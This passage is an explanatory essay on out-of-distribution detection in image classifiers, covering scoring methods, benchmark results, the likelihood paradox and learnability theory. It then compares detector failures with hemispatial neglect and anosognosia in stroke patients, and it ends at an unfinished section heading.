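The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an image's features are from the nearest class average, relative to how much those features usually vary. If the features are uncorrelated, a difference of 5 units from the average adds 25 to the squared distance for a feature with a variance of 1, but only 0.25 for a feature with a variance of 100.

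Nearest-neighbour distance compares the picture with individual training pictures:

s(x) = −‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖,

where z₍ₖ₎ is the k-th closest feature vector in the training data. It doesn't assume that each class forms a neat cloud, but the detector has to store the training features.

*CORE* points out that MSP and energy share a blind spot. The matrix W maps some directions in the feature vector to zero, so two pictures whose features differ only in those directions have identical logits, and no score computed from the logits can separate them. The two distance scores avoid this collision inside the classifier because they use the features directly, but they can't undo an earlier collision, such as one caused by the software shrinking the picture.

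### Reading FPR@95

The usual measure of a detector is FPR@95, the share of OOD inputs it wrongly accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of normal inputs. Suppose a test has 1,000 normal pictures and 200 OOD ones. The tester sets the threshold so that 950 normal pictures pass. If 60 OOD pictures also pass, FPR@95 is 60/200, or 30%.

The name FPR@95 is confusing because "positive" means "accepted as normal", so a false positive is a missed OOD picture, not a false alarm. A detector that ignored the pictures and flagged 5% of them at random would have an FPR@95 of 95%.

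Most of a detector's alarms can be false even when this figure is low. If 1% of 10,000 incoming pictures are OOD, the detector in this example catches 70 of those 100 but also flags 5% of the 9,900 normal ones, or 495, so about 88% of its alarms are false.

Papers also report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen normal picture scores higher than a randomly chosen OOD one. Guessing gives 50%.

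### Results on current benchmarks

Most large tests use classifiers for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, ran 21 detectors on a strong ImageNet classifier, EVA02-L, and reported the best detector for each of 14 existing OOD collections and a new one of their own. A selection shows how much the difficulty varies:

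| OOD pictures | FPR@95 of the best detector |
|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 1.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 5.8% |
| NINCO | 16.9% |
| Textures | 21.2% |
| SSB-hard | 33.1% |
| IN1k-OOD | 48.2% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k (new) | 65.0% |

These figures somewhat overstate how well a detector would do in practice, because the researchers picked the best one for each collection after seeing the results. The best detector for the plants was not the best for NINCO, and a developer doesn't know in advance what kind of OOD picture will turn up. On the other hand, some of the older collections accidentally include objects from ImageNet classes, so a detector that rightly accepts them loses points. Every image in NINCO was checked to remove such cases.

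Results also depend heavily on the classifier. *DAVIS* (Hassan et al., 2026) reports that the detector ASH-S had an average FPR@95 of 32% on one network (DenseNet-121) and 99% on another (EfficientNet-b0), which is worse than flagging pictures at random. Plain MSP got 65% and 67% on the same networks. In *RankOOD* (2025), nearest-neighbour distance had a higher AUROC than MSP on pictures very different from the training classes (93.2% against 90.1%), but a lower one on pictures that resembled them (81.6% against 83.3%). *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports that even on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, three established detectors wrongly accepted between 32% and 64% of OOD pictures on average.

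The new collection is hard because its pictures come from ImageNet itself. An earlier project relabelled the 50,000 validation pictures and left 2,597 without a class. Annotators examined these and confirmed that 655 show something outside the 1,000 classes. One shows a Denison barb, a fish that ImageNet had labelled an electric ray. All 655 had once passed a human check as members of an ImageNet class, so they are easy to mistake for one.

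The researchers then tested whether the difference was missing from the models' vectors or merely unused. They took models that match pictures with words, and compared each picture with the 1,000 class names and with a list of names of other things. The score is

s(x) = A / (A + B),

where A is the picture's total similarity to the class names and B its total similarity to the other names. With SigLIP2-g, the best of these models, FPR@95 was 71.8% without a list of other names. It fell to 51.3% when a language model supplied about 20 close relatives of each class, and to 6.0% when the list contained the correct names of the OOD objects.

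No real detector has the correct names in advance, so none could be expected to reach 6.0%. But that result shows that the vectors contained enough detail to separate most of these pictures, and that the ordinary scores didn't use that detail.

### Domain feature collapse

Detectors can also miss pictures that are nothing like the training data. *Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) examines classifiers trained on pictures from a single domain, such as satellite photos or slides of colon tissue. Training on tissue slides does little to teach a classifier the features that all slides share, because those features don't help distinguish one type of tissue from another.

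Their theorem makes this precise. Divide a picture x into class features x_y, which determine its label y, and domain features x_d, which show what kind of picture it is. Assume that x_d and x_y are independent. Assume also that training finds a representation z that keeps everything relevant to the label and minimizes

L = I(x; z) − β I(z; y),

where I is mutual information and β sets how much accuracy counts relative to compression. The theorem states that I(x_d; z) = 0, so the representation contains no information about the domain features. The proof goes roughly as follows:

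1. The network computes z from x without randomness, so I(x; z) equals H(z), the number of bits that z uses on average.
2. Every z that keeps all the information about the label has the same I(z; y). The one with the lowest loss is therefore the one with the smallest H(z).
3. The domain features are independent of the label, so storing them uses extra bits without improving the predictions.
4. The best z therefore stores none of them.

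Suppose the diagnosis takes 1 bit and the grain of the slide, which is unrelated to it, takes 2 more. A representation that stores only the diagnosis has a loss of 1 − β. Storing the grain as well raises the loss to 3 − β and does not improve the diagnosis.

The independence assumption is strong. In real pictures, the edges and textures that distinguish two tissues probably also help to distinguish tissue from handwriting. Real networks also don't compress fully, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. As with missing images, training doesn't determine how the network responds to kinds of pictures it was never trained on, so it might place a handwritten digit among the tissue slides or far from them.

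For partial compression, the paper uses Fano's inequality, which sets a minimum error rate for anyone trying to recover a fact from limited information. If two domains are equally common, and a classifier guesses the domain d from z with error rate e, then

H_b(e) ≥ 1 − I(d; z),

where H_b(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e). If z contains 0.1 bits about the domain, at least 32% of the guesses are wrong. With 0.5 bits, the minimum is 11%.

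As with probes, a detector's success proves that the features contain the information, but a detector can also fail when the information is there. Yang and colleagues say they did not measure I(x_d; z) directly.

The paper's abstract reports an FPR@95 of 53% on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, for models trained on medical images. In the detailed results, 53.0% is the average over eight out-of-distribution image collections for a network trained on colon tissue and scored with MSP. That network's FPR@95 is 38.2% on MNIST, 3.3% on chest X-rays and 96.1% on textures.

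An error rate of 38.2% is still poor, since no person would mistake a digit for stained tissue. But on the same network, Mahalanobis distance reduced the average from 53.0% to 12.5%, and nearest-neighbour distance to 13.2%. The features must therefore have kept a lot of information about the domain, so this network's collapse was at most partial and much of the failure came from MSP.

### Two sets of features

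Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment with 11 datasets, including butterflies, playing cards, food, satellite photos and yoga poses. For each dataset, they left a third of the classes out of training and tested whether detectors could flag both those classes and pictures from other domains. The table shows the average FPR@95 for ten of the datasets (they excluded rocks as an outlier). "Frozen" means they used a pretrained model without training it further.

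| Model and score | Unseen class, same domain | Foreign domain |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned ResNet-50, MSP | 61.8% | 38.9% |
| Fine-tuned ResNet-50, Mahalanobis | 59.9% | 16.2% |
| Fine-tuned DINOv2, nearest neighbour | 61.9% | 25.4% |
| Frozen DINOv2, nearest neighbour | 79.7% | 0.9% |
| Frozen DINOv2 filter, then fine-tuned ResNet-50, nearest neighbour | 64.3% | 2.5% |

Comparing DINOv2 before and after fine-tuning, using the same score, is fairer than the usual comparison between the fine-tuned ResNet with MSP and the frozen model, which differ in both the network and the score. Fine-tuning DINOv2 on a narrow task made it worse at detecting that an image wasn't tissue, raising the error on foreign domains from 0.9% to 25.4%. It also made the model better at telling tissues apart, lowering the error on unseen classes from 79.7% to 61.9%.

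The proposed remedy, domain filtering, uses both sets of features:

1. Run the picture through the frozen model and measure its distance to the 50th nearest training picture.
2. Reject it if this distance exceeds a threshold that 99% of the training pictures fall below.
3. Otherwise, pass it to an ordinary detector that uses the fine-tuned model's features.

The filter should reject only about 1% of normal pictures. It could still fail if the frozen model had seen only one of the two domains, normal or foreign, in its own training. The researchers tried to check this with two medical domains that they considered unfamiliar to DINOv2. With colon tissue as the normal data, the frozen model wrongly accepted only 0.1% of chest X-rays.

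On the rock dataset, the filter and nearest-neighbour detector together accepted 52.5% of foreign pictures because outliers in the training pictures had loosened the threshold. The dataset is fairly varied, with close-ups of minerals, outdoor rock formations and what seems to be a marble countertop. Setting the threshold to accept 98% of training pictures reduced the share of foreign pictures accepted to 27.9% but caused more false alarms.

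Domain filtering would help with perceptual gaps when software sends the wrong kind of file. It does not help with unseen classes, where the error stays above 60%. A prescription that has lost its decimal point would also pass the filter, because it still looks like a prescription.

### Generative models that prefer foreign pictures

A detector can instead use a model of the pictures themselves. A generative model can learn to estimate the likelihood p(x) of a picture x, meaning its probability density under the training distribution. The detector could then reject any picture with a low likelihood, regardless of the classifier's output.

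Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, showed that this can fail completely. They trained a model called Glow on CIFAR-10, which contains small photos of animals and vehicles, and then gave it pictures of house numbers. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, where a lower figure means that the model considers the picture more likely. New CIFAR-10 photos averaged 3.464 and the house numbers 2.389. Each picture consists of 3,072 numbers, so the house numbers came out ahead by

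(3.464 − 2.389) × 3,072 ≈ 3,300 bits

per picture. Two other types of generative model made the same mistake. The effect is not symmetrical, because a model trained on house numbers did not prefer the CIFAR-10 photos.

One reason is that the most likely single picture need not resemble a typical one. If you draw 3,072 numbers independently from a standard bell curve, the density is highest where they are all zero, but nearly every set of draws is about √3,072 ≈ 55 units away from that point. *WAIC, but Why?* (2018), which reported the same failure, notes that likelihoods don't show where most of the probability lies.

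In *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity*, Osada, Takahashi and Nishide (2024) tested five models of the same general type as Glow and concluded that less complex images end up in high-density regions. If so, a likelihood check might accept a blank image, one of the inputs that is most important to catch.

One response is to flag pictures whose likelihood is unusually high or unusually low. *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2021) objects that the reasoning behind this assumes that pictures like house numbers could also come from the distribution of CIFAR-10 photos. In *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, Kim (2026) distorted each picture before scoring it, distorting it more the less it resembled a stored set of normal pictures. Normal pictures then received higher likelihoods than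 abnormal ones, as they should. But the method also worked when the model received only noise in place of the picture, which suggests that the improvement came mostly from the comparison with the stored pictures.

Li and colleagues give a more general reason to doubt likelihood. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a picture is OOD depend on the ratio

p(x | OOD) / p(x | normal),

and a model of normal pictures supplies only the bottom half. In their example, normal data follow a bell curve centred on 0 and OOD data follow one centred on 2. A perfect model of the normal data gives lower scores to points further from 0 in either direction, which works out to an AUROC of about 86%. A badly wrong model centred far to the left gives lower scores to points further to the right, and gets about 92%. The better description of the normal data makes the worse detector.

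### What can be learned from normal data alone

All these detectors learn from normal examples but then have to recognize something they have never seen. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) investigated whether any algorithm can do this reliably in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* They call the problem learnable if, with enough normal data, an algorithm can get as close as we like to the best possible detector for every case it might face.

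OOD detection is generally not learnable if normal and OOD inputs can overlap. When a picture could belong to either group, the best decision depends on how common the OOD ones are, and normal training data contain no information about that. A collision between a normal input and a damaged one is an extreme form of overlap.

Detection can fail even when normal and OOD inputs don't overlap, because a finite set of examples leaves gaps where an OOD input could fall. Fang and colleagues proved that detection can be impossible in this case, though it becomes learnable under extra conditions, such as when OOD pictures clearly differ from normal ones in both subject and style. They conclude that nobody should expect a single algorithm to work everywhere.

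Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, are more optimistic. They let the amount of data needed vary from case to case. Separation alone is still not enough, but detection is learnable if every OOD input is more than some known distance τ from every normal one. Their method accepts any input within τ of a training example and rejects the rest. It never accepts an OOD input, and it wrongly rejects fewer normal ones as the training set grows. Detection can also be learnable without a minimum distance if the data is smooth.

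This may explain why detectors do well on plants and badly on near relatives of ImageNet classes. However, a detector can only use distances that exist in the representation it works on, and when two inputs collide there, the distance between them is zero.

### Do the scores measure the right thing?

Li and colleagues argue that better scores won't fix the problem, because the common ones don't measure whether an input came from a different source. MSP and energy measure whether the classifier is unsure which label to choose, and distance scores measure whether the features are unusual for the training data.

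Researchers trained a network to recognize airplanes, cats and trucks, and then showed it dogs. The network had never needed to tell cats from dogs, so its features for the two largely overlapped, and Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the normal classes with an AUROC of only 53.7%. Scores based on uncertainty can also mistake normal inputs for OOD ones. A normal ImageNet photo that contains several objects has more than one reasonable label, so the classifier is unsure about it. These scores separated such photos from OOD ones with an AUROC of only about 60%.

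The problem also occurs in text. BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, was right 96.3% of the time on in-distribution data. On two other collections of sentence pairs, its uncertainty scores had an FPR@95 above 95% and 92% respectively, hardly better than random flagging. Failing to flag new inputs isn't always harmful, however. One of the collections, SNLI, involves much the same task, and if a model handles the new sentences well, there is no reason to reject them.

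The paper also tests the usual remedies:

- Larger models help, but slowly. Even with DINOv2's largest version, a simple classifier trained on examples of both groups still had an error of over 5% on a hard collection. The authors call this error irreducible, though a more flexible classifier might reduce it.
- Training the model to be unsure about sample OOD pictures improved detection on most collections. It also reduced accuracy by over 10% on altered versions of normal pictures, which the model should ideally have handled.
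- Adding an "anything else" class works if the examples resemble what turns up later. A network that learned keyboards, porcupines and an "other" class of cups and skyscrapers could reject bottles and cans, but not hamsters and mice.
- Measuring how uncertain the model is about its own parameters becomes less useful as normal data accumulate, because that uncertainty shrinks even for pictures unlike anything in the data.

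Researchers have continued to refine the scores. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses the gap between the top logit and the others, and reports an FPR@95 2.26% lower than that of MSP, which is a small gain for a problem of this size. The experiments by Rozumnyi and colleagues are better evidence against the pessimistic view, because they show that the necessary detail can be present in a general-purpose model. However, the detector needed to know what the OOD pictures might be in order to use that detail, which supports one of Li and colleagues' points.

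A score can also be useful without measuring exactly the right thing. An error of 1.2% on plants is good enough for many purposes. But nobody can tell from the score alone whether a new input is one it works on.

### Unusual and unperceived

Even a perfect OOD detector would not reliably identify perceptual gaps, because a model can perceive an unusual input and miss a feature of an ordinary one.

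| | The input looks ordinary | The input looks unusual |
|---|---|---|
| A gap affects the answer | A letter-counting question; a question whose image failed to upload; a prescription that lost its decimal point | A photo mostly covered in noise |
| No gap | Most requests | A sharp photo of a rare fish; a familiar word split into odd tokens |

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector helps with the noisy photo. It flags the rare fish needlessly if the user only wants to know its colour, since the model receives the colour accurately. It also misses every case where the input looks ordinary but a gap in what the model receives affects the answer.

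Such a detector would catch few letter-counting errors. Suppose a model gets half of 1,000 letter questions wrong. The questions look like normal text, so a threshold that accepts 95% of normal text flags about 50 of them. If the detector's score is unrelated to whether the model can count the letters, it catches only about 25 of the 500 errors. A stricter threshold would catch more errors, but it would block the same share of correct answers.

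Whether a detector flags a missing image depends on what data it learned as normal. Chat models process huge amounts of text without pictures, so a detector that learned from all of it would treat "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" with no image attached as an ordinary text prompt. A detector that learned only from prompts with pictures would flag the missing image, but it would also flag every plain text conversation. To catch a question about a picture that isn't there, a detector has to compare the question with the evidence that arrived, instead of checking whether either looks familiar.

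## Patients who do not notice what they cannot see

People can also lose part of their input without noticing. After a stroke on the right side of the brain, some patients eat only the food on the right of the plate. *Visuospatial Neglect* (Zebhauser, Vernet and colleagues, 2019) describes how, if someone turns the plate round, these patients find the rest of the food and may ask whether it has just been added.

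Patients with hemispatial neglect fail to attend or respond to one side of space, and loss of sensation alone does not explain this failure. The neglected side is opposite the damaged half of the brain and is usually the left. Many patients are also unaware of their own neurological deficit, a condition called anosognosia.

### Tests of neglect

In a cancellation test, the patient has to cross out every target on a crowded page, such as every bell among drawings of other objects. Patients with severe neglect mark only the bells on the right. They usually search from right to left, and when they find a new target, they may accuse the examiner of having just put it there.

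In line bisection, patients try to mark the middle of a horizontal line, and those with left neglect put the mark too far to the right. For example, a patient who responded only to the right-hand 12 cm of a 20 cm line would mark the middle of that part, which is 14 cm from the left end of the line instead of 10 cm.

Objects on the right make the problem worse by holding the patient's attention. *Is Anosognosia for Left-Sided Hemiplegia Due to a Specific Self-Awareness Defect* (Gainotti, 2023) describes an experiment in which patients cancelled lines by either drawing over them or erasing them. They missed fewer lines on the left when they erased, because the lines on the right then disappeared.

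Neglect can affect imagined scenes too. Bisiach and Luzzatti asked patients from Milan to imagine standing on one side of the Piazza del Duomo, the cathedral square, and to describe it. The patients described only what was on their right. When they imagined standing on the opposite side, they again described only what was on their right, which now included the features they had left out. They evidently remembered the whole square but could describe only half of it from each viewpoint. Poor eyesight can't explain the omissions, because the patients were describing the square from memory.

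### Does the brain process the neglected side?

Marshall and Halligan's burning house study (1988) is the best-known evidence that what a patient doesn't notice can still affect her choices. They showed a patient two drawings of a house that were identical except for flames on the left of one. She said the drawings were the same, but when they asked which house she would rather live in, she usually chose the one that wasn't on fire.

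This result has not held up well. In *Burning houses revisited*, Moore, Hobden and colleagues (2025) gave a longer version of the task to 54 stroke survivors, 21 of whom had neglect. Some pictures had shading in place of the flames. Only one patient met the preset criteria for reliably preferring the intact pictures while reporting that the two were identical, and that patient did not have neglect. Five more patients met adjusted criteria, but only one of them showed signs of neglect. All six avoided the shaded pictures much as they avoided the burning ones, so they were probably not responding to the meaning of fire.

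Better evidence comes from a related condition called extinction. Patients with extinction can detect a single object on the left but miss it when another appears on the right at the same time. *Seeing without a Scene* describes a patient with neglect whose examiner held up one object on each side. With two identical coins, the patient reported only the one on the right. With a coin on the right and a key on the left, the patient reported both. With a white plastic fork and a silver metal one, the patient reported only the fork on the right.

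The colour of the forks apparently made no difference because the examiner had asked what the objects were. An experiment in which five patients saw coloured letters on a screen confirmed this. When patients had to name the letters, they missed the left one more often if the two letters were the same, and the colours had no effect. When they had to name the colours, only a match in colour had this effect. Whether patients noticed the left-hand item depended on whether it matched the other one, so their brains must have processed it to some extent first.

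*The Effect of Stimulus Duration and Motor Response in Hemispatial Neglect* found no sign of such processing in reaction times. Patients took as long to respond to targets they neglected as to displays with no target. But reaction time is only one possible sign of processing, so this result doesn't refute the findings with letters and colours.

### Half-blindness, blindness and paralysis

Hemianopia is the loss of half the visual field, caused by damage to the visual pathway or the visual cortex at the back of the brain. It often occurs together with neglect and can look similar. Zebhauser and colleagues list several differences:

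| | Neglect | Hemianopia |
|---|---|---|
| Senses affected | Often touch and hearing as well as vision | Vision only |
| Boundary | Awareness fades gradually towards the affected side | The loss follows the vertical midline |
| Gaze | Turns away from the affected side | Turns towards it to compensate |
| Line bisection | Mark too far from the affected side | Mark often too far towards it |
| A cue on the affected side | Can help temporarily | Has no effect |
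| Brain's electrical response to visual stimuli | Nearly normal | Differs between the two halves of the field |
| Awareness of the problem | Reduced | Sometimes reduced at first, but quickly improves |

*Hemispatial visual inattention masquerading as hemianopia* (Kooistra and Heilman, 1989) shows why blindness and inattention can be difficult to tell apart. The patient seemed blind in the left half of her visual field when she looked straight ahead or to the left, but the defect eased when she looked to the right. Hemianopia moves with the eyes, so a change of gaze would not have eased it. Her problem was therefore at least partly one of attention.

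Anton syndrome is more extreme. Damage to the visual cortex leaves the patient blind, but the patient does not recognize the blindness and confabulates, giving false accounts without intending to deceive. *Anton syndrome after subarachnoid hemorrhage and delayed cerebral ischemia* reports that most people with this kind of blindness know they are blind. Damage to the visual cortex is therefore not enough to cause the unawareness.

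Patients can also be unaware that one side of their body is paralysed, a condition called anosognosia for hemiplegia. It varies in severity. The neurologist Macdonald Critchley distinguished several forms, including a lack of concern about the weakness, unawareness of it, attempts to explain it away, and outright denial with confabulation (Vallar, 2024, *Body schema and body image as internal representations of the body*).

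A patient can be aware of one deficit and not another. *Anosognosia for hemiplegia with preserved awareness of complete cortical blindness* reports on a 51-year-old woman who did not recognize her paralysis but realized almost immediately that she could not see. Her case suggests that the brain has no single system for noticing deficits, since damage to such a system should have made her miss both.

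### How common neglect and unawareness are

Neglect affects about 29% of people with damage to one side of the brain, according to *From evidence to action*, a set of Italian clinical recommendations. The rate is 38% when the damage is on the right and 18% when it is on the left. It falls over time, from 45% in the first week to 40% between one week and three months, 29% between six months and a year, and 20% after a year.

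The severity of the stroke matters even more. *Spatial Neglect in Stroke* used records of 88,664 admissions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland in which the patient was still in hospital after three days. Overall, 30% had neglect, ranging from 4% after mild strokes to 84% after severe ones. Patients often recover from neglect. *Predicting individual long-term prognosis of spatial neglect* followed 42 patients who had neglect about a week after a stroke on the right side of the brain. About 1.6 years later, 12 (29%) still had it.

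Estimates of unawareness vary widely. For paralysis or weakness on one side of the body, *The neurological implications of metacognition* (Hulbig, 2026) gives a rate of 10–18% among acute stroke patients, while Gainotti cites a range of 8–34% for acute hospitals. In one study, the rate fell from 44% to 20% as the time since the injury increased. For hemianopia, *Adaptation to poststroke visual field loss* cites three studies with rates of 62%, 19% and 16%. The 16% is the share of patients who did not complain of losing part of their visual field, some of whom may have known about the loss without mentioning it.

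Comparisons within the same patients are more informative. Gainotti found five studies that had assessed awareness of paralysis and also of neglect or visual loss. In all five, patients were less aware of the neglect or visual loss. In one, 12 of 36 patients (33%) were unaware of their paralysis, and 28 of 32 (88%) were unaware of their visual problems. In another, which had 57 patients, 10 were aware of their weakness but not their neglect, and 2 were aware of their neglect but not their weakness.

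Gainotti attributes this difference to the right half of the brain, which he argues works more automatically and less consciously than the left because it lacks language. A simpler explanation is that paralysis is easier to discover. Falling when trying to stand up is clear evidence of a problem, whereas a page with half the bells unmarked looks finished to the patient who missed them.

### Missing feedback and the discovery theory

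The oldest explanation for unawareness of paralysis is that patients no longer get feedback from the affected limb. Vuilleumier (2004), in *Anosognosia*, traces this idea back to Joseph Babinski, who introduced the term "anosognosia" in 1914. A patient who can no longer sense where the arm is might have no direct sign that it did not move.

The neurologist David Levine extended this idea into what is now known as the discovery theory. It has three steps:

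1. Losing a sense does not automatically make a person feel that something is missing.
2. The person has to discover the loss by noticing failures, such as bumping into door frames, and working out their cause.
3. A patient remains unaware if other problems, such as confusion or poor memory, prevent this.

Neglect could make it harder for patients to discover what they are missing because they also look to the left less often. *Computational Neuropsychology and Bayesian Inference* models this as a change in the brain's prior assumptions that makes looking to the right the best strategy. A patient who follows that strategy collects little evidence that anything exists on the left.

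But hidden evidence cannot fully explain why patients are unaware of their paralysis. In *Theoretical, Clinical, and Rehabilitative Aspects of Anosognosia*, Gainotti (2026) cites research in which examiners showed patients their paralysed limbs on the right, where neglect did not hide them, and the patients still denied the weakness. *Beliefs in Right Hemisphere Syndromes* concludes that the loss of sensory information may be necessary for this kind of unawareness but is not sufficient.

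Levine's theory is compatible with that result because it also requires a failure of reasoning. The theory therefore predicts that unaware patients will do worse on cognitive tests than aware ones. In *Updating beliefs beyond the here-and-now*, Kirsch, Mathys and colleagues (2021) found no significant difference in memory or general cognition between 11 unaware patients and 15 aware ones. This is weak evidence against the theory, because only about half of the patients took the general test, and the unaware ones scored lower on average (17 against 21 out of 30).

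### Comparing intended and actual movement

Another theory is that the brain fails to monitor the body's movements correctly. When a person decides to lift an arm, the brain predicts what the movement will feel like and compares the prediction with the sensations that follow. A mismatch signals an error. If the brain can't make this comparison properly, the prediction goes uncorrected and the person feels the arm move even when it hasn't.

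Kirsch and colleagues describe an earlier experiment of theirs that supports this account. Patients who were unaware of their paralysis had an illusory feeling of movement when they planned to move the arm themselves, but not when they expected someone else to move it. If missing feedback from the arm were the only problem, the patients' intention should have made no difference.

The comparison theory can't explain unawareness of neglect or blindness, because there may be no intended movement to compare. It also doesn't easily explain why patients don't learn from other evidence, such as repeated falls and what doctors and relatives tell them.

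### Failure to update beliefs

Kirsch and colleagues' 2021 study tested whether patients who notice a failure use it to revise what they believe about themselves. All 26 patients had one paralysed side after a stroke in the previous four months. The experiment used tasks that need two hands, such as putting on gloves, cutting food or buttoning a shirt, and went as follows:

1. The patient rated how well they would be able to do the task, from 0 (not at all) to 10 (extremely well).
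2. They tried it for up to a minute.
3. They rated how well they had done.
4. They rated how well they would be able to do it now.

Each patient did this once with the objects 30 cm to the left of centre and once, with a different task, 30 cm to the right. Nobody could do the tasks, so the accurate rating was always 0.

Before trying, the unaware patients gave much higher ratings than the aware ones. After trying, most of the unaware patients recognized that they had failed, about equally on both sides. In the final rating, most patients stayed close to their rating of the attempt on the right but raised their rating again on the left, as if they had learned little from the attempt. The researchers call this a failure to update counterfactual beliefs, meaning beliefs about actions the person is not currently performing.

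The result is a problem for any theory in which patients are unaware only because they can't detect their errors, since most had detected this error a moment earlier. However, they could have detected it by seeing that the gloves were still on the table, so their internal comparison of intended and actual movement may still have been faulty.

The team then compared the final ratings with a formula for combining an old belief with new evidence:

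new rating = old rating + w × (rating of the attempt − old rating).

The weight w determines how much the attempt counts. In one version, it depends on how confident the patient was in each rating. In the other, w = 1/(1 + n), where n measures the severity of the patient's neglect. If the old rating is 8 and the rating of the attempt is 2, a patient with n = 0 should lower the old rating to 2, while a patient with n = 3 should lower it only to 6.5.

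On the left, the neglect version was significantly closer to the patients' actual ratings than the confidence version. Kirsch and colleagues conclude that neglect reduces the influence of observed errors on general beliefs, which is plausible but goes somewhat beyond the evidence. Each patient had a single neglect score, so the formula gives the attempt the same weight on both sides and doesn't itself explain why the sides differed. The difference between the sides was also only just statistically significant (p = 0.04) in 11 patients, who each did one task per side.

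### Motivated denial

Some patients may avoid knowledge that would be too distressing. Babinski noticed that some of his patients had feared paralysis greatly for years before they developed it, and then seemed not to notice it. In the 1950s, Edwin Weinstein and Robert Kahn tested their view that unawareness is a psychological defence by asking patients' relatives what the patients had been like before they fell ill. *Case report of anosognosia for hemiplegia* recounts that the unaware patients had used denial to cope with problems more often than the aware ones. However, the patients' current behaviour could have influenced the relatives' memories.

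Gainotti's 2026 editorial mentions a patient who became aware of his paralysis by watching videos of himself and was so distressed that he tried to avoid further sessions. Such distress might make someone want to deny their paralysis, but the case doesn't show that distress caused the patient's earlier unawareness.

The same editorial cites evidence that negative comments such as "This is wrong" improved patients' awareness, while praise had no effect. If denial simply protected patients from distress, we might expect criticism to increase denial. Patients also learn from criticism that they have failed, so that information, rather than the emotion, may have improved their awareness.

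Two other findings are hard to explain by motivation alone. The woman who recognized her blindness but not her paralysis had accepted one devastating loss. Vallar also notes that stimulating the balance organs on one side can improve both neglect and unawareness of paralysis. Clinicians can do this by putting cold water in the patient's ear, which gives the patient no new reason to accept bad news.

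Patients' excuses don't show whether they knew about the problem either, because a patient who knew and one who did not could give the same excuse. When examiners ask patients how they could have missed every target on the left, some reply "I was tired" or "This task was boring". Zebhauser and colleagues point out that such confabulation, which can sound like deliberate evasion, often occurs in patients with impaired executive functions, the abilities people use to plan and control their behaviour.

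No single theory fits all of these cases. The discovery theory best explains why a loss can go unnoticed at first, and impaired updating explains why some patients remain unaware after clear evidence. Failed comparison offers a reason why patients feel movements that did not happen. Motivation probably contributes in some patients.

### Lacking a representation and representing a lack

The philosopher Daniel Dennett, in *Consciousness Explained* (1991), distinguishes the absence of a representation from the representation of an absence. Each eye has a blind spot where the optic nerve leaves it, but people don't see a hole there. Dennett argues that the brain doesn't need to fill in the hole, because it never represents one. When someone sees a black patch on a wall, by contrast, the brain does represent the patch.

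According to *Unconscious knowledge*, patients with neglect find the word "neglect" annoying and say that there is no left side of space. They do not report a dark or empty region, which might have prompted them to wonder what belonged there.

Dennett's distinction explains why a loss need not come with a feeling of loss, but not why some people find out about it and others don't. People with hemianopia also lack half their visual input, yet most soon learn about it. Patients with neglect often have clues as well. *A Scientific Approach to Conscious Experience, Introspection, and Unconscious Processing* reports that they read only the right half of a page and then wonder why the text is incoherent. They notice that something is wrong but do not trace it to their own perception.

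### How far the comparison with OOD detectors holds

The closest parallel with out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors is that a monitor may depend on the faulty representation. A detector that computes its score from a classifier's features can't flag a difference that those features do not contain. A patient who has drawn half a flower and checks whether the drawing is complete may be relying on the same impaired representation of space that produced the half flower. If so, both checks fail for the same reason, which is that they leave out whatever the original process left out.

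That reason follows from the mathematics for detectors, but it is a hypothesis for patients, and it fits neglect better than paralysis. Most of the unaware patients in Kirsch and colleagues' study registered their failed attempt, so they had the information, but it had too little influence on what they believed afterwards.

Patients may report that what they see seems complete. A detector's remaining input can "seem" complete only in the sense that its score falls within the normal range. Part of the explanation for patients still applies to detectors, because a score that measures how unusual the present features are doesn't account for a missing feature unless its absence changes the others. In Dennett's terms, a prompt whose image failed to upload lacks a representation of the image, while an error message represents its absence.

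Patients' confabulated excuses and models' mirages are both fluent, specific and false, but this similarity is not evidence of a common cause. Patients give their excuses after someone confronts them with a failure, and they often have damage to the systems that control behaviour. A model produces a mirage in reply to an ordinary question, and its training never penalized such replies.

Another descriptive parallel is that both patients and detectors can miss some things while noticing others. A patient can recognize their blindness but not their paralysis, and a detector can reliably reject pictures of plants but accept pictures of unfamiliar fish. The patient's pattern suggests that the brain monitors different abilities separately, whereas the detector has one score, which works when the pictures happen to lie far from the training data.

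Neglect often spares the early stages of vision, so it is closer to cases in which a vision-language model's encoder keeps a detail that the answer does not reflect than to cases in which resizing has destroyed the detail. Hemianopia is a better comparison for destroyed or missing input, because the visual signal is lost early and no cue brings it back.

Neglect also varies from moment to moment. A cue on the left or time pressure can reduce it, and Zebhauser and colleagues report that a sedative can bring it back in patients who had recovered. A standard detector, by contrast, gives the same picture the same score every time, but language models do change their answers with the wording of the prompt. For both people and models, if a cue that contains no information about the missing detail restores a correct response, the detail must already have been available.

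Finally, neglect and anosognosia follow damage to a system that once worked. For decades before the stroke, the patient had two working arms and was right to believe that both worked. Most detectors never had the ability they lack, although fine-tuning can remove one, as when DINOv2 became worse at rejecting pictures from foreign domains. A closer match for the patient would be a model whose camera develops a fault after training, so that what the model learned about normal pictures no longer applies. Even then, the patient's brain may recover over the following months, while a model with fixed weights will keep making the same errors until someone repairs the camera or retrains the model.

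## Inferring that something is missing

When asked to cross out every bell on a page, patients with neglect cross out those on the right and conclude that there are no more. This would be sound reasoning if they could see the whole page. Failing to see something is evidence that it is absent only if the observer would have seen it had it been there. The same condition applies to an AI system that checks an X-ray for a fracture or a contract for a missing clause.

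### When failing to detect something is evidence

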